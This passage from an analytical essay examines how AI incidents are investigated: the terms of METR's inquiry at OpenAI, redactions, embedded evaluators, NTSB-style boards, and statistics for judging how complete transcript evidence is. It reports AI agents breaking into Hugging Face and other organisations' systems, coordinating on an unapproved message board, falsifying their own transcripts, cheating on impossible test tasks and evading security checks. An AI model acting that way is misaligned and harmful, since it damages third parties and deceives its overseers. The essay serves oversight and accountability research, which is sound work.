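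Cen and colleagues found that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the cases often settled. A settlement may be good for the claimant, but other users of the same system may never hear about the flaw.

### The fear of writing things down

The threat of a lawsuit can affect evidence long before anyone files one. If a memo about a February escape could cost Northmere millions in court, someone may advise engineers to telephone instead of writing it. In 2024 the federal judge in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine criticised how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid certain terms, and some employees copied lawyers into emails to make them look privileged.

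That case was about competition, but there is similar evidence from computer security. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers often told technical investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, and sometimes to write no report at all. A company that follows this advice may never learn how to prevent the next breach. AI developers have the same incentive to keep quiet about risks, though neither example proves that they teach their staff to do so.

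Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers should document more. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability. They also cite a study that described "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

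They are right about a company that acts on the warnings it records. If Northmere had fixed its test environment after the February memo, the memo would be excellent evidence of care. The memo hurts the company because managers ignored it. A developer that expects to override some of its engineers' warnings still has a selfish reason to prefer that nobody writes them down, and better advice on record-keeping will not change that.

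### Aviation's bargain

Aviation tries to weaken this incentive by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the main international rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and countries should not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or certain other records for any other purpose unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations.

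American law also provides that no part of an NTSB accident report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)). This lets the Board name a probable cause without deciding who pays.

The Board's regulations apply the bar only to reports containing its conclusions. Victims can still use its investigators' factual reports, question witnesses and hire their own experts. This resembles *Upjohn* in protecting the analysis while leaving the facts available.

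The same section of the U.S. Code restricts access to cockpit recordings, but a judge can let a party have one after listening to it privately and deciding that the published parts of the transcript, and any other parts the party has obtained, would not be enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit the recording's use to that case. Courts could use the same procedure in AI cases for transcripts that contain users' personal data or details of a security flaw.

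Copying the restriction for all transcripts would be a mistake. One reason to protect cockpit recordings is that pilots have to work while being recorded and might talk less freely if every remark could end up in court. An AI agent has no comparable privacy interest. Interviews with a developer's staff are a better candidate for protection, because an engineer who fears a lawsuit may say less about why she let a test continue.

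In exchange for these limits, the Board can compel evidence if necessary. It can issue subpoenas, and the U.S. Code's *Aviation enforcement* section allows it to sue in federal court to enforce several of its investigative powers. Companies usually cooperate, but they know that refusing would only delay the Board in getting the evidence.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to volunteer mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They suggest a separate system for each. The US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots,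 technicians and air traffic controllers.

### What AI would need for the same bargain

In AI, the people who can investigate incidents independently are mostly not the people who can compel evidence. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack to understand it, but they could not punish OpenAI or demand files from it. California's Attorney General could issue a subpoena, and then sued. The European Commission can demand documents from the developers of the most capable models and test the models itself, but it can also fine those developers. An engineer who speaks frankly to either authority may help build a case against her employer.

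Barring incident reports from damages suits would serve the public poorly unless an investigator could check them. Without one, Northmere could write a soothing account of the hospital escape that nobody could verify or use against it in such a suit. American railways have both protection and outside investigation. The U.S. Code bars the use in damages suits of reports that railways must file on their own accidents, but the Secretary of Transportation can investigate the same accidents and issue subpoenas.

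An AI investigation board would therefore need the power to obtain transcripts, models and staff testimony without the developer's consent, and the right to choose its own scope. With those powers, it could have investigated DseWiki and the Hugging Face attack together, whether or not OpenAI thought they were connected. It would also need enough engineers to read the evidence and a duty to publish its findings.

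The strongest objection to no-blame investigations is that they could let a reckless company off. Aviation's limits reduce this risk without eliminating it, because they leave regulators free to impose penalties and victims free to sue using other evidence. If an air accident looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI can take over as lead investigator. An AI law would need a similar exception for a developer that knowingly concealed a danger or destroyed evidence.

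There is also a case for having a board start by investigating only incidents in which a model breaks into somebody else's systems or causes serious injury, and leaving the rest to internal review. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. The wiki incident might not, since Satter and Seetharaman describe the agents' messages on outside sites as closer to spam than to hacking. The board would therefore also need discretion to investigate a minor incident that looks like part of a pattern.

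## Terms of access for outside investigators

Until an AI investigation board exists, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine an incident. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena said in September 2026 that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. A developer can attach terms to its permission, and those terms determine what the investigators can prove.

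Suppose Northmere lets an investigator read the transcripts from May, when its model copied the hospital's files, but none from earlier months. She could explain accurately how the model escaped in May but could not discover that it had also escaped in February, so her report would make the May escape look like the first.

### What METR asked for and what it got

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on much narrower terms. The table compares the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the inquiry that followed.

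| | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | What the agents did and why, whether they would have done worse, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work | Seven questions about the attack, none of them about training or fixes |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site for three people |
| Data | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, and searches of the training data | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
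| Models | The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Interviews | Staff | Nine researchers |

The Decoder adds that METR saw a place for narrower first investigations, which could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry fits that description. But as of November 23, METR's *Updates* list of publications included no second investigation into how training had produced the behaviour.

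OpenAI chose the period for METR's investigation, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second. Agents had been leaving each other unapproved messages since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

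These exclusions leave some of OpenAI's claims without outside support, including that its production review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. METR thought it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would have blocked many of these actions, but it did not investigate this. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before both reports came out on August 26, and it did not check the claims in it. Because the reports came out on the same day, readers could easily assume that one confirms the other.

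Six of the seven questions resembled ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a good question because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets are impossible to attack in the required way, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

One researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they obeyed instructions from the message board, but METR could not investigate this because training was out of scope. Readers therefore learn how the test encouraged the attack, but not whether OpenAI's training also encouraged it.

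The interviews were similarly limited. METR asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the incident, and questioned them about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. They were sensible people to ask, given the seven questions, but METR would have needed different witnesses to find out why staff let an ExploitGym run continue on June 27.

### Six days in OpenAI's offices

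OpenAI originally offered two days. If the inquiry had ended then, the public would have learned much less.

| Visit (2026) | New data | METR's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and the main message board, which arrived late on the last day | Unable to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | Explanations of how OpenAI had built the datasets | Better informed about the agents' reasoning, but very unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
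| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had | Able to trace who wrote most messages, and aware that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR did not choose the search terms or the results, and later found that the set contained only a minority of the relevant activity. On August 3, METR proposed a broader collection. OpenAI replied that assembling everything METR had asked for would take substantial extra time, and preferred to continue with the existing data.

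METR then submitted a draft that named the missing activity as a limitation. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the problem through its own analysis and invited the team back to study a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI selected them with a simple search that METR could inspect. The right to publish limitations may have helped METR get better data, because OpenAI could either supply the transcripts or let readers know that they were missing.

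Even six days were too few to read everything, so METR used AI models to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. It had little time to study several sets of results, including the set on agents evading security checks. That gap matters because California's reporting duty may depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

The Indian Express reports that the researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They did much of the writing elsewhere, and at one point METR admits it is not certain which agent gave an order because METR was off the premises when it added its account of the incident.

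A developer can reasonably refuse to send its logs to an outside investigator's office, because investigators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. The developer could still let the investigator return to its site to check the final draft against the logs.

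### The redactions

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI's concern was legitimate, because competitors may be able to use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models. But limiting the number of quoted passages is a crude form of protection, because some passages reveal much more than others.

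OpenAI also removed information about how it had trained and used the internal model, and the number of times the agents' containers had reset. METR marked both gaps, which is much better than leaving them unmarked because readers can see that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators say whether they think redactions have hidden anything important. METR wrote that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe the gap, METR would have had to change that sentence.

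The statement is valuable because it is the investigator's judgement, not the developer's. But it covers only information that was important to METR's conclusions, and other readers may need different information. Suppose the investigator at Northmere concludes that a faulty network rule let the model out, and the company deletes the number of patients whose files the model copied. She could truthfully write that nothing important to her conclusion was missing, even though the number would be important to patients.

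The statement also cannot cover what OpenAI never showed METR, or matters outside the seven questions. Readers cannot see the deleted passages, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

That trust is easier to justify if the investigator sometimes publishes an unfavourable statement. METR did so in November 2026, in a report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. A reader who compares the two statements learns that the redactions in the Anthropic report matter more.

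A second reader could provide a stronger check on redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. A regulator could likewise read both versions of METR's reports and confirm that a redaction statement was fair without publishing the deleted passages.

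### Was the inquiry independent?

Redwood Research's chief scientist was one of the three investigators, but its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told reporters that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

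Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the secrecy. She told the same reporters that outsiders should be able to examine AI developers because they can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

This case suggests that an inquiry can have some independence even if its subject can edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. OpenAI brought the team back twice and gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also raised the processing limit for the team's AI models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. METR then published an explanation of the agents' motives that contradicted OpenAI's first one. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and OpenAI called it an important one.

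Money is a less serious concern than access. METR took no fee, but it used OpenAI's models for free and estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth of credits on the inquiry. Funders committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August, so it could afford to lose free use of the models if it offended OpenAI. But it cannot read OpenAI's transcripts without the company's permission.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that the team knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

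Few investigators would admit this, and METR's admission makes its factual findings more credible, but it also gives readers a reason to be cautious about the report's tone. OpenAI commented on more than confidential details, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of those edits may have been improvements, but readers cannot tell which ones METR would have made if it had no need to work with OpenAI again.

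After an incident, it would help if investigators published both their final report and their draft from before the developer's comments, with only the confidential passages removed from the draft. METR (2026) did something similar when Anthropic planned to revise part of a risk report in response to METR's comments. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

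On this evidence, METR reached its own conclusions, but only about the questions OpenAI let it ask. Calling the report "independent" without mentioning this limit would be misleading.

### Longer access and more redactions

METR worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence appeared in the public one. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) said that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access had let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

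By early October, METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had left test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR had not listed a report on these incidents by November 23. Its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

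That November report still shows what longer access can achieve. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, with what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data". As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but used free tokens. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration.

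Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his explanation.

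He may be right about the details, but his argument also shows a problem with measuring independence by access alone, because the more secrets an investigator sees, the more the developer will want to delete from her report. After eleven weeks of access, she may be well informed but publish a report that leaves out much of what she knows. Investigators therefore need separate terms for access and publication.

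### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work inside their companies. These "embedded evaluators" would follow a model's development rather than arrive after an incident. If one had been at OpenAI in June, they might have asked about the strange activity in the research systems while agents were still using the package server and before anyone had chosen which dates to investigate.

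The promises are voluntary, and so far the terms vary widely. Anthropic says that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including access to training and staff. It named Accenture, a consulting company, as the first evaluator and will pay for the work. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would have difficulty meeting that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

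METR has no comparable business with Anthropic. By mid-October it had a team of six with employee-level access there. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the step but argues that six people cannot audit a leading developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff. Even with access to everything, six people would have to choose what to read, so they could investigate one incident thoroughly but could not assure the public that nothing else had happened.

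OpenAI named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists the restrictions on them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of its evidence comes from the companies' own announcements:

- METR will work under "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October, when it asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.
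- Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, which can withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and will select the staff whom Apollo can interview.
- Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- Goodfire will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, a phrase that nobody has defined.

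Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI calls the assessments "collaborations", but the label matters less than who chooses the staff to be interviewed. If Northmere could choose, it could let an assessor interview the engineer who fixed the network rule but not the one who wrote the February memo. Security concerns rarely justify preventing a confidential conversation with an employee, even if they might justify hiding part of a document.

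Shorter placements can be productive if the question is narrow. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. By comparison, three people had six days to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

### How air accident investigators use the companies' experts

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates, because an aircraft's manufacturer understands it best. Under the NTSB's party system, investigators invite organisations whose staff or products were involved, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to become parties to the investigation. The parties send technical specialists, who help gather facts in groups that NTSB staff lead.

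The parties cannot send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. The parties need the Board's approval before they release information about the investigation. They can propose findings, but they do not take part when the Board's staff analyse the evidence, and the Board decides the probable cause.

OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the dates and controlled what they could release. Under a party system, a public board would have invited OpenAI's engineers to help and decided for itself what to publish. The board would certainly have needed those engineers, since METR relied on OpenAI's staff to explain the datasets, retrieve exact times and help check millions of other entries from the package server.

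The Board can also remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information that the Board had not yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The Board's investigation continued without Tesla as a party, whereas METR's investigation would probably have ended if OpenAI had withdrawn its cooperation in August.

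The party system has its own conflict of interest. RAND, a research organisation that studied it at the Board's request, warned in 1999 that the parties best able to help are also the most likely to face lawsuits over the accident. It recommended that the Board use more outside experts. An AI board could follow that advice by hiring METR, whose staff would then have the Board's legal powers behind them. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar partnership.

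### Monitors whom a court appoints

American courts can also appoint a monitor to check that a company is obeying an order. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to review the company's competition policies and training at its expense. Apple complained about his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives and directors, and asked the courts to stop him. The judge refused, and an appeals court let him continue on the understanding that he would stay within his remit.

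Bromwich's position suggests that a company can pay a monitor without ruining his independence, provided that somebody else appoints him and settles disputes over access. Apple paid Bromwich but could not dismiss him. OpenAI did not pay METR a fee, but it could have chosen not to invite the team back.

Courts usually appoint monitors only after a judgment or settlement, which is too late to preserve the evidence of an AI incident. Monitors normally check future compliance rather than reconstruct what happened. They would be more useful for checking whether a developer had made the changes that an investigation recommended.

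### What a report should publish about its terms

None of the AI reporting laws described above requires outside investigators to publish their terms. METR voluntarily published many of the terms listed below. An investigator should settle the terms in writing before work begins and record any later change.

1. **Investigators:** who chose them, who employs them, and what other business they have with the developer.
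2. **Questions:** the full list, who proposed each one, and which questions the developer refused.
3. **Dates and systems:** who set the limits, why, and what relevant events the investigators know of outside them.
4. **Data:** who selected it and how, when each part arrived, and which requests the developer turned down.
5. **Interviews:** how many people the investigators spoke to, what jobs they do, who chose them, and whether a manager or company lawyer was present.
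6. **Models:** which of the models involved the investigators could run, and with which safeguards switched on.
7. **Time:** the days on site, the number of people, and any analysis that they did not have time to read.
8. **Payment:** fees, free computing and any promise of future work or access.
9. **Redactions:** what the developer could remove, the reason for each removal, and whether the investigators consider any of them important. The report should also name anyone else who has compared it with the full text.
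10. **Other edits:** every substantive change made at the developer's request, including changes of emphasis, preferably with the earlier draft.
11. **Publication:** who chose the date, and whether the investigators could have published without the developer's consent.

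## Measuring how much of the evidence is missing

An investigator can publish every term of her access and still not know how much relevant activity her evidence misses. Completeness is the share of relevant activity that a body of evidence captures. She can estimate it only by comparing her evidence with a record compiled in a different way.

### Why a large selection can mislead

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts for METR by searching for things like Hugging Face's domain name and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for learning how the agents broke in, but poorly suited to estimating what share of agents joined the attack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (58 per cent) joined it. In a set chosen for signs of the attack, the share would be close to 100 per cent, and reading more transcripts chosen the same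 way would not correct the overestimate.

How much missing evidence matters depends on the claim. A single transcript can prove that an agent did something. But if an investigator wants to say that a behaviour was rare, began on a certain date or never happened, she has to consider the transcripts she doesn't have.

The public record of AI incidents has the same weakness. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) studied 18 incidents from that summer and warned that they could not estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because the record contains only what somebody noticed and disclosed. They also describe a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because the Institute also counted the uneventful runs, its result gives a rate of about 8 per cent, though only for that test.

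### Tracing messages back to their authors

METR could not count the transcripts it had never received. It did have a copy of the message board, which contained messages from agents whose transcripts were missing. It used the board to test the transcripts:

1. Draw 100 messages at random, leaving out files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments.
2. Search the transcripts for the point at which an agent wrote each message.
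3. Treat the share of messages traced as an estimate of the share of activity that the transcripts capture.

In the first set, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced three of them to their authors. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a sample of 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those.

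For the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, METR drew a new sample of 100 messages on any subject. It traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them and six more to a likely agent.

METR published no margins of error for these results, so the table adds exact 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson intervals. If investigators trace k of n messages, the lower limit is the true share at which they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of tracing k or more, and the upper limit is the true share at which they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of tracing k or fewer.

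| Transcripts | Search | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | METR | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | OpenAI, closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | OpenAI, larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | METR, exact action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300 | METR, exact action or likely agent | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to almost 100% |

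METR's first result supported little more than the claim that the transcripts probably captured less than half of the attack messages. An estimate of one fifth would have been far too precise. METR's draft was suitably cautious, claiming only that the transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the relevant activity.

Even the estimate of "less than half" assumed that the search worked. OpenAI found six authors where METR had found three, so METR's search missed at least half of the authors it could have found. The intervals account for chance in which messages the investigators sampled, but not for authors the search failed to recognise. With OpenAI's count of six, the upper limit rises to 68 per cent, so "a minority" is no longer a safe conclusion.

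A sample with 20 times as many messages narrowed the interval from 44 percentage points to 10. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent it had traced, to allow for authors its search had missed. The smaller sample of 15 was still useful because it gave METR a good reason to question the set before anyone published conclusions based on it.

### What the test could not measure

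The final test distinguishes missing agents from missing parts of an agent's run. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The sample alone supports something closer to "probably 95 per cent or more". But many of those agents' transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and one agent's background program was still posting about three and a half hours after its transcript ended. Other parts were lost when an agent's container reset. METR therefore estimated that it could see a bit over 90 per cent of board activity.

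The agents also used channels other than the board. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95 per cent of the unapproved messages sent through the package server, an estimate METR found plausible but did not check carefully. If the board carried exactly 95 per cent and the transcripts captured 90 per cent of that, METR could see agents writing about 86 per cent of those messages. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face's own datasets, though METR's searches suggested this was a small minority of the traffic.

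The test also counts messages rather than agents, so an agent that read the board but never wrote on it could not appear in the sample. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, so a record from Hugging Face, the injured party, would be more independent. With Hugging Face's permission, an investigator could draw 100 events from its logs and look for the agents responsible.

### What the fuller set changed

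Before its third visit, METR had seen "PHASEONE" in many messages and assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the fuller set of messages, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name.

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the message board. A later agent, given the same task, took a similar name and became one of the main organisers. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Because of these findings, METR changed its account from agents sharing tips to hundreds of agents, some of them coordinators, working on joint projects. An earlier search for deception had also missed the falsified transcript entries.

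Some findings still come from the smaller set. METR ran automated checks on 10 to 30 of the original 285 transcripts to judge whether agents understood that the attack was off limits. Many of those agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. This is good evidence that agents often knew it was off limits, but it does not show what percentage of all 1,200 knew.

### Claims that something never happened

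Incident reports often include the reassuring statement "We found no other escapes." Its value depends on how many records the reviewers checked, how they chose those records, and how reliably they could spot an escape.

Suppose Northmere has 200,000 transcripts. It draws n of them at random and finds no escape. If a share p of all the transcripts contains an escape, the chance that a random sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

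p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With n = 1,300, the bound is 3/1,300, or about 0.23 per cent.

This assumes that the search recognises every escape it comes across. If it detects only a share r of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

With n = 1,300 and r = 0.5, that is 3/650, or about 0.46 per cent. Finding no escapes in the review would then be compatible with about 920 escapes among the 200,000 runs. Northmere could truthfully say that it had reviewed 1,300 transcripts and found no escapes, and few readers would guess that the total could be near 920.

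A detection rate of one half is not too pessimistic, since METR's first search for authors did no better. Investigators can estimate the detection rate, r, by hiding known examples among the records and counting how many the search finds. The formula also assumes that each escape has the same chance of detection. If the search cannot detect some kind of escape, r is zero for that kind, and clean transcripts are no evidence that it didn't happen, however many there are.

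Random sampling is the assumption investigators are most likely to break. METR searched its 1,300 transcripts for agents warning a human about the attack and found three to six that considered doing so and none that did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's set contained only those that had used the message board, where other agents were urging them to take part in the attack. Putting 1,300 into the formula therefore wouldn't give a valid limit on how often OpenAI's agents in general would warn someone.

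For the agents on the board, METR had a nearly complete set, so a different calculation is needed. If k agents had warned a human and the search detected each with probability r, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − r)ᵏ. With r = 0.5, the chance of missing all of them is about 6 per cent for four agents and about 3 per cent for five. A search with r = 0.5 that found nothing would therefore rule out five or more cases at the 95 per cent level, but not one or two. METR likewise said that its scans could not rule out stronger examples of deception, especially if they had occurred only a few times.

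### How lawyers test a document search

Lawyers in large civil cases face much the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones they must hand over. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search of about 40,000 documents in a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20 per cent, partly because people had described the same accident in many different words. A developer that searches for "escape" could likewise miss an agent that described its escape as "using the available network route".

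Lawyers now use two measures to check searches for relevant documents. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which lawyers estimate by reading a random sample of the discards.

Suppose a search of 100,000 documents keeps 10,000, of which 8,100 are relevant, and discards 90,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the search missed about 900 relevant documents, so its recall is about 8,100 out of 9,000, or 90 per cent.

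A low elusion rate can be misleading by itself. If only 100 of the documents kept had been relevant, the same 1 per cent would mean that the search had found 100 of 1,000 relevant documents, a recall of 10 per cent. A developer that reports only the elusion rate could make a very bad search look good.

In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, an American price-fixing case, the court approved a protocol in 2018 under which an expert would check a sample of about 3,000 documents without knowing how each had been classified. If software had sorted the documents, 2,000 of the sample would come from those it had excluded. The protocol treated recall (the share of relevant documents that the review found) of around 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate review. No general rule requires this method or that figure, and American law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect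 one.

METR's message test was in effect a recall test, with the board serving as the list of what there was to find. For an elusion test, OpenAI would have had to draw a random sample of the transcripts it had not supplied and let METR check them for signs of the attack. Using both tests would give stronger evidence, because an elusion test could also find agents that had left no trace on the board. A court could order both tests, or an investigator could ask for them in her terms of access.

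Recall of 80 per cent is often good enough in a lawsuit, where many documents repeat the same facts. It is much less reassuring in an AI incident investigation if the missing 20 per cent might include the only transcript of a break-in at a hospital.

### The incident that Anthropic missed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that the review had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

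Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident. To get results quickly, it had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set from other runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, three months before what had been thought to be the first case. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

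The figure of 141,006 did not account for runs that the search had never reached, although its precision suggested a thorough count. The formula for claims of absence would not have helped either, because it covers only the population from which the records came. Anthropic should first have listed every evaluation it had run and checked which ones could access the internet. It deserves credit for publishing the correction and explaining how the mistake happened.

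Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan found all four incidents again, but this is a small test of its recall. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for four out of four runs from about 40 to 100 per cent, so the scan might still miss more than half of such incidents. Those four may also have been easier to find than an unfamiliar incident, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

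An elusion test would not add much here. The initial scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing relevant, the upper bound on the share missed would be 0.1 per cent, or about 472,000 transcripts. To bring it below 100 transcripts, they would have to read about 14 million without missing anything. For events this rare, investigators would learn more about the scan by hiding realistic test cases in the data or by comparing the transcripts with a separate record, such as network logs of every test machine that contacted an outside address.

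### What outsiders' records added

Public websites can supply such a record. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is based mainly on the logs of a security service that visits web pages on request and reports what it finds. Agents had been using the service to reach parts of the internet that they could not open themselves. The researchers, several of them from the AI research laboratory Transluce, collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

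They dated agent activity to at least March 6, 2026, two months before the earliest of the three agent incidents they compared it with. They also found possible traces of it from November 2025. Agents had also tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government institute. Dating the start of such behaviour from the developers' disclosures would have put it too late.

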